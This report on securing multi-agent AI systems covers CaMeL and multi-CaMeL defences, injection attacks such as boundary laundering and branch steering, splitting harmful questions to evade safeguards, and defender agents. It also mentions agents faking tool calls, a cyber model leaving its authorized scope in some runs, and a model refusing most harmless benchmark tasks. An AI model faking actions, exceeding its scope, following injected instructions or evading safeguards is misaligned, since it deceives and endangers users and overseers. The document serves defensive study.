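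A delegation log should let an investigator trace an action back to its source. If the mailer sends the wrong file, the log should lead from the email to the orchestrator's brief, then to the web reader's report, and then to the page that contained the instruction. For each step, the harness needs to record the agent's identity, which agent started it, the exact messages, the tool calls and any approval. It should store the log where the agents can't change it. The agents' own accounts aren't enough, since some of OpenAI's agents faked tool calls in July.

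### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, combines several of these measures for a single agent. It builds on Simon Willison's idea of using one model to plan without seeing untrusted material and another, which has no tools, to read that material. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting.

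1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program with three steps, which are to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the channel's messages in a variable and labels them with their source and with who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an email address. It has no tools, so if one of the messages contains a hostile instruction, the most it can do is return a wrong address.
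4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the channel. Anything calculated from a labelled value gets a label too.
5. Before the interpreter sends the message, a security policy checks the tool, its inputs and their labels. The policy is a short function that allows or blocks the call.

Because the privileged model never reads the channel, a hostile message can't add a fourth step to the program. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity. It doesn't prevent data-flow attacks, in which the program runs as planned but with the attacker's address in place of Bob's. The labels and policies are meant to prevent those attacks.

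CaMeL can block legitimate requests. In the same example, a policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would stop the attack, but it would block the user's request too, because Bob's real address also comes from the untrusted channel.

### CaMeL's security and usefulness

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, along with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. In the original evaluation, two attacks counted as successful. One was a harmless quotation from hotel reviews that met the benchmark's scoring rule for a successful attack, so it wasn't a real failure. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, and the attacker had changed the document.

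Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but find it less useful than its supporters suggest. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a full run in which an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 but let some attacks through. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), by contrast, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of systems without it.

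Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that much of the drop in tasks completed by CaMeL comes from its policies. On banking tasks with the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 harmless runs. With the policies off, it completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded. In two of the successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, which gave the attacker control over the plan.

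Garby and colleagues also have a rival system, so neither low score comes from a neutral party. Ilia Shumailov of the AI Sequrity Company, meanwhile, co-wrote the papers on CaMeL and two later extensions of it, one for agents that operate a computer and one for teams. The scores depend on the model, the policies and how well the researchers adapted CaMeL to the benchmark, so a builder should test it on the tasks the team will do.

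A high security score can also overstate what the policies achieve. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack by whether a normal plan for the task contained the tools the attack needed. In 97 of them, the plan lacked those tools, so writing the plan in advance is generally enough to stop the attack. Only the other 47 test whether CaMeL can protect the data within a plan.

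They also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" at the start and changes it to "not rich" if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, even though its value now reveals that the balance isn't low. The ordinary software around the interpreter also leaked information because it retried failed programs. Each time a policy blocks a program, the block can reveal one bit of a secret, so unlimited retries can reveal all of it.

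Their own system has a machine-checked proof that labels follow data correctly. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked for a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The system lets a plan declare certain untrusted data acceptable, and the plan had done so here. Without that option, the system blocked the attack but couldn't complete the user's task. Labels can't show whether a file contains the payment the user intended, so this case needs human approval.

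CaMeLoT adds a check before the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT maps every path the program could take and searches for one that skips the approval. If it finds one, the privileged model has to repair the program before any tool runs. The check can reject safe programs because it assumes a loop may repeat any number of times.

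### How CaMeL compares with detectors

Nasr and colleagues didn't include CaMeL among their 12 defences, and the scores above come from AgentDojo's attacks, not from attackers who spent days trying to defeat it, so the two kinds of evidence can't be compared directly. There is still good reason to expect CaMeL to hold up better than a detector, which fails as soon as an attacker finds the right wording. The model that writes CaMeL's plan never reads the attacker's text, so no wording in that text can change the plan. An attacker would have to look for a software fault, a missing policy or a plan that already contains something harmful.

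Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried that last approach on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so its program must include a branch for everything that might appear. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. To demonstrate an attack they call branch steering, the researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent followed its planned steps for closing cookie notices, which took it to the attacker's website. Policies offer little help because the same click could close a notice or delete a file. The design kept at most 57% of frontier models' normal performance.

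### Extending CaMeL to a team

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent delegates to another, even if every agent uses it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The database contained a hostile instruction to email the data to an outside address.

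The database agent and the orchestrator followed their normal plans, because CaMeL kept the database's contents away from their privileged models. But the orchestrator's program put the summary into the notification agent's brief. The notification agent treats a brief as a user request, so its privileged model read the hostile instruction and added an email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

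They also prove that in any hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change the team's plan. The proof assumes that users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another, which is a normal request for a team. It doesn't show that every request is unsafe.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each brief into a message and variables. The subagent's privileged model reads the instructions in the message. It can use the data in the variables in its program but can't read that data. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to the variables as they move between agents. In the applicant example, the message to the notification agent would contain the instruction to send the attached text to Julie, and the summary would be passed as a variable.

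Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams and ran 949 attacks for each model and setup, with CaMeL's policies off. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

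Multi-CaMeL seems to add little on this benchmark, since only about nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded with ordinary CaMeL in each agent. But all nine used boundary laundering, even though the benchmark's attacks weren't designed to exploit it. An attacker who knew about this weakness could target it directly, so Multi-CaMeL may help much more in practice.

The low attack success rates without CaMeL may also overstate how well the models resist attacks. Flash Lite completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, so it may sometimes have been too weak to carry out the attacker's task. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's rate of zero doesn't show it is immune, since participants in a large public competition found successful attacks against every frontier model tested.

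On AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance work with an orchestrator and four subagents, ordinary CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models tested, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from ordinary CaMeL, and the loss may keep shrinking as models get better at planning ahead.

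Some failures came from subagents that couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar, such as figures for a different period. The parent's program was already complete, so it used the wrong data and the error went undetected. The guarantee also covers only teams in which each subagent has one parent and communicates only with that parent and its own subagents. Teams with shared memory or messages between peers would need further protection.

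### The orchestrator as a checkpoint and a weak point

A hierarchy gives the builder one place to check every brief and report. The orchestrator has the user's original request, so it can detect unrelated requests in a report. Central checking can also limit the spread of ordinary errors. But an attack that takes over the orchestrator can reach every subagent, and if the orchestrator crashes or uses up its budget, the whole job stops. Using a stronger model as the orchestrator doesn't necessarily reduce the danger. In Triedman and colleagues' CrewAI tests, attacks succeeded more often with the stronger of two orchestrator models.

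A compromised orchestrator can do more damage if it also controls the safeguards. In the team with separated permissions, it could leak sales figures through the web reader, send a misleading draft to the two colleagues or waste the budget, but it couldn't email the attacker or delete the sales records. If it could edit the permission table, it could do everything in the "before" column. Permissions, spending limits, approvals and logs therefore belong in ordinary software outside the orchestrator. When the orchestrator starts a subagent, it should be able to pass on only permissions the user has granted for that job.

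A builder also has to decide whether the orchestrator should read the subagents' reports. An orchestrator that reads them can notice that Birch's financial year ends in June and ask a follow-up question, but it can also read an attacker's instruction. Under multi-CaMeL it can't read them while it plans, so it can ask about the financial year only if its original program allowed for that question. For a routine job with access to money or private data, the fixed plan is probably worth the loss of flexibility. For open-ended research on public information, an orchestrator with few permissions can read the reports at little risk.

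A second model that reviews the orchestrator's decisions may help, but the same attack could work on it if it reads the same text. Reviewers also make mistakes. In Sourati and colleagues' tests, the verifier approved most of the strong models' wrong answers.

### Official guidance

On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, linked the autonomy and interconnectedness of these systems to unexpected behaviour, unclear accountability and agents gaining excessive privileges in its announcement of the guidance. The guidance recommends building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance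 on Securing Agentic AI Systems*. On its own page, the Australian agency, ASD's ACSC, also advises organizations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks.

Nikolaou and colleagues report that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, considers prompt injection the most significant risk for applications that use agents.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two relevant projects, both at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes showing how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments by April 2 on how to identify and authorize agents, audit their actions and limit prompt injection. These topics match the measures above for identities, permissions and logs, but the paper doesn't yet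 set requirements.

The other project adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* treats multi-agent systems as a separate case and describes them as agents that coordinate their actions with limited human supervision. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists the multi-agent case as proposed, and its only draft controls are an outline for predictive AI. Builders of agent teams therefore don't yet have a set of NIST controls to follow.

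## Defending against people who misuse agent teams

Permissions, approvals and logs protect an honest user's team, but they don't help when the user is the attacker, because whoever owns the orchestrator can switch them off. The model's provider and the target can still act. The provider sees every request that reaches its model and can refuse it or close the account, and the target controls its own network.

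### Why single requests reveal little

A subagent that only charts revenue figures can't recognize a fraudulent report, and neither can a filter that reads only its request.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a question into parts. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak open models got wrong, that a safety-trained model refused, and that strong models without such training could answer. GPT-5, which has safeguards, answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. When the attacker used a weak model without safeguards to split each question into parts for GPT-5 and combine the replies, 50.6% of the answers were correct. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, and the gain was smaller for cybersecurity questions, partly because models refused fewer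 of them.

The researchers then tested detectors and reported their AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random malicious case a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Reads one request | Reads the most suspicious requests in an account's history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a small safety filter | 0.60 | Not reported |
| The same filter, trained on examples of the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 |
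| Llama 3 70B, a general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

History helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose suspicion scores follow a bell curve, and malicious requests score slightly higher on average. An AUC of 0.60 then corresponds to a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Averaging the scores of n independent requests from one account gives

AUC = Φ(0.36 √n / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10 requests the AUC is 0.79, and with 30 it is 0.92. But if only 3 of the 30 requests are malicious, it falls to about 0.56. Brown and colleagues therefore kept up to 30 of each account's most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones. This helped, but false alarms still rose sharply when malicious requests made up a small share of an account's traffic.

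### Linking accounts

These results assume that each attacker keeps to one account. Brown and colleagues discuss attackers who use several accounts but didn't test this case. An attacker needs something extra for every new account, such as another payment method or identity check, and frequent switching can look suspicious.

A provider can compare payment details, network addresses and repeated text to look for accounts run by the same group. Accounts used by an agent team may be easier to link than those used by people, since one harness tends to write similar briefs and one agent's output often appears in another's input. Anthropic found and banned the accounts behind GTG-1002, but it hasn't disclosed how the group divided its work among them. There seems to be no public measurement of how well providers can link accounts.

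### Most flagged accounts are innocent

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's million accounts are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It would flag 99 malicious accounts and about 1,000 legitimate ones.

- It flags 99 malicious accounts (100 × 0.99).
- It also flags about 1,000 innocent ones (999,900 × 0.001).
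- The share of flagged accounts that are malicious is 99 / 1,099, or about 9%.

If the provider closed every flagged account, it would ban about ten innocent users for each attacker. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half the flagged accounts to be malicious.

The detectors in the benchmark are much weaker than this. If account scores also follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.86 that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts catches only about 6% of the malicious ones. The provider would find six attackers among roughly 1,000 flagged accounts.

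A flag is therefore better used to start a review or a milder response. For example, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a risky cyber request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Security work and privacy

A provider can also narrow the search, for example to accounts that do security work. If all 100 attackers are among 10,000 such accounts, the same detector flags only about 10 innocent accounts, and 91% of its flags are correct. But security professionals also look for flaws and write exploits, so the detector will probably flag them by mistake more often. With a false alarm rate of 5% in this group, only 17% of the flags are correct.

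Blocking causes similar problems. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and considers the new safeguards just as robust. If Anthropic is right, many of the earlier blocks weren't needed for safety.

Longer histories improve detection, but they require the provider to keep and reread more of its customers' conversations. A security firm's requests may describe flaws that its clients haven't fixed yet, so a stored history would be valuable to a thief. Some defenders already limit what they share. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, restricted its trials of Anthropic's Mythos to small datasets to avoid exposing sensitive government data on another company's servers, according to The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

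A provider can reduce the intrusion by keeping only suspicious requests, deleting them after a fixed period and letting users appeal. But a short retention period also helps an attacker who works slowly.

### Restricted access to the strongest cyber capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic both check a customer's identity before providing their strongest cyber capabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which automated identity checks, in February 2026 and added more tiers in April. By August, it offered two tiers under the name Daybreak. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes Daybreak Blue as a tier for defensive work with general models and Daybreak Red as a tier for specialized models that can also develop exploits.

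In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing. In June, US export controls forced it to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the government had lifted the controls by June 30. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access for vetted security teams.

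The arrangements in early November 2026 were as follows.

| User | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| General public | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, with cyber safeguards | Fable 5.2, which blocks penetration testing and exploit writing |
| Vetted security teams | GPT-6 Cyber for some Daybreak Red customers, with access for the rest planned within weeks | Mythos 5.2, through the verification program |
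| Other organizations | Subsidized access for essential services | Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a code-scanning product for enterprise customers |

Neither company keeps the underlying capability entirely away from the public. OpenAI rates Terra as Critical for cybersecurity but released it to all paying ChatGPT users. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches this level if, using tools, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

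In September, Astra became the first model at that level, and *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI would later release it broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full power. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 likewise share one underlying model. An attacker who got past the public version's filters could therefore reach much of the restricted capability.

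Checking the customer also doesn't guarantee that the agents will stay within their authorized scope. Without its usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left that scope in 0.07% of graded runs, down from 5.51% for its predecessor, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. At that rate, 10,000 such runs would produce about seven violations. OpenAI has added checks that the model's behaviour matches the customer's authorization, and by default it accepts programmatic requests only from approved networks, which makes a stolen account less useful.

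### Open models and several providers

Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers have no account to close and no provider watching their requests. They can also remove the model's safety training with modest further training. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by at least six months, and AISI's July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 suggest a similar lag. Restricting access to the best closed models therefore probably delays attackers by months rather than years.

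Account bans still matter when open models are nearly as good as a provider's, because the provider may offer faster hardware and a better harness than attackers can set up themselves. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models without safeguards.

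Teams that mix models are also harder to monitor. The attacker in the covert-misuse benchmark used a model without safeguards to divide the task and combine the answers, so the strong model's provider never saw the whole task. Jones and colleagues had already shown that individually safe models can cause harm together.

Each provider sees even less when an attacker uses several. In the bell-curve example, a provider that sees all 30 malicious requests achieves an AUC of 0.92, but if the attacker splits them evenly among three providers, each achieves only 0.79. The providers could recover some of the difference by sharing warnings about payment methods, network addresses or recurring prompts, but they would then also share data about innocent customers.

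### Defender agents on the target's network

Attackers can avoid the providers, so likely targets need their own defences. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had AI agents defend practice networks. The agents could change passwords, add firewall rules and isolate machines. The attacker always ran Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured within an hour when the defenders also ran Opus 4.6.

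| Placement of the defender | Flags lost, 6-host network | Flags lost, 30-host network | Cost of defence, 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | None |
| One agent on a single host | 4 | 18 to 21, depending on the host | $1.85 to $2.30 |
| A separate agent on every host | 0 | 0 | $63 |
| One agent with administrator access to every host | 0 | 0 | $1.31 |

An agent on a single host did little to stop the attacker, because the attacker could go through other hosts with the same flaws. The perfect scores on the larger network are less impressive than they look, because the defenders got them by using firewall rules that made every server unreachable. Those rules would also have shut out the organization's own staff and customers, but the experiment counted only stolen flags, not lost service.

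The researchers also tested two scenarios that were more realistic, in which the defender had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and full knowledge of the network. On a company network, an undefended attacker took control of 11 of the 13 hosts in about four hours. Against an Opus defender, it took six in about 12 hours and still gained control of the company's user accounts. The defender had changed those accounts' passwords but left the default password on a monitoring system that recorded the new ones. In another undefended run, where some workstations crashed, the attacker also took only six hosts, so part of the apparent improvement could be chance.

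A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker on the company network after about 20 minutes, while Opus took two hours. But alias2-mini did not change the important passwords and later locked itself out, and the attacker again compromised 11 hosts.

In the other scenario, which had a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the undefended networks. It compromised no hosts in seven hours against Opus, which detected its scans after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. It also compromised none in a run of under five hours against alias2-mini, but that defender had put its firewall rules on its own machine and wasn't monitoring the part of the network under attack. Strong passwords and other existing protections stopped the attacker, so a short run with no compromised hosts doesn't by itself show that the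 defender worked.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarize their results by saying that defenders cut attacker success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% comes from the company network, where attackers compromised six hosts with a defender present and 11 without one. The range doesn't match the results for agents placed on single hosts or alias2-mini's failure on the company network. The study tested defenders in only four scenarios, with few repeated runs, and the attackers were noisy even when told to be stealthy, which made them easier to detect. The researchers' employers sell security agents and practice networks, so they have a commercial interest in good results for defender agents.

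A defender agent can also become a target. In an early run where both agents used the same machine, the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. For a likely target, the easiest improvement is better password handling, because default, reused or carelessly stored passwords gave the attacker nearly all its access in the two realistic scenarios.

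### Finding and fixing flaws first

Defenders can also use agents to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, according to IBTimes Australia. According to the same article, the model also helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. TechCrunch, as cited by The Vanguard USA, described the 948 as potential issues for which OpenAI prepared patches, and reported that the search cost $1.2 million (about $1,270 per issue).

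Most of these figures come from the company that sells the model. Mozilla's assessments provide some outside evidence, though Mozilla works closely with Anthropic. Help Net Security reports that a Mozilla engineer also said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox.

European agencies provide a more independent check, although this account of their results comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The agencies reviewed 27 software projects with models from several sources, and the software's maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed. OpenAI doesn't give the number of issues that the maintainers didn't assess, and the confirmation rate doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed.

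There is less evidence about patching. Poland's CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in router software. The vendor fixed them, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had seen. But people directed this work and the vendor released the fixes, so this case doesn't test automated patching. No one seems to have independently measured how often agents' patches fix a flaw without breaking something else.

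Slow patching also means that faster searching may help attackers more than defenders. Suppose either side needs 30 days to find a flaw, after which an attacker needs 10 more days to build an exploit and defenders need 60 more to confirm the flaw, write and test a fix, and get users to install it. If a team of agents cuts each side's search to one day, the attacker finishes after 11 days instead of 40, and the defenders after 61 instead of 90. The attacker is still 50 days ahead and can now search for many flaws at once.

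Defenders may not need large teams. On the 30-host network, one agent with access to every machine did as well as 30 separate agents at about a fiftieth of the cost. On the company network, alias2-mini started 66 parallel agents and directed most of them at the wrong problems. These results don't show whether orchestration helps defenders, because the researchers didn't compare a defending team with a single agent that had the same permissions and budget.

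Restricted access gives defenders some time to fix flaws. If they get a capability six months before open models provide it to everyone, and each flaw takes 60 days to fix, they can fix what they find in the first four months before the capability is widely available. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for essential services, which could help smaller organizations use that time, though a hospital that takes a year to install updates would still be exposed.
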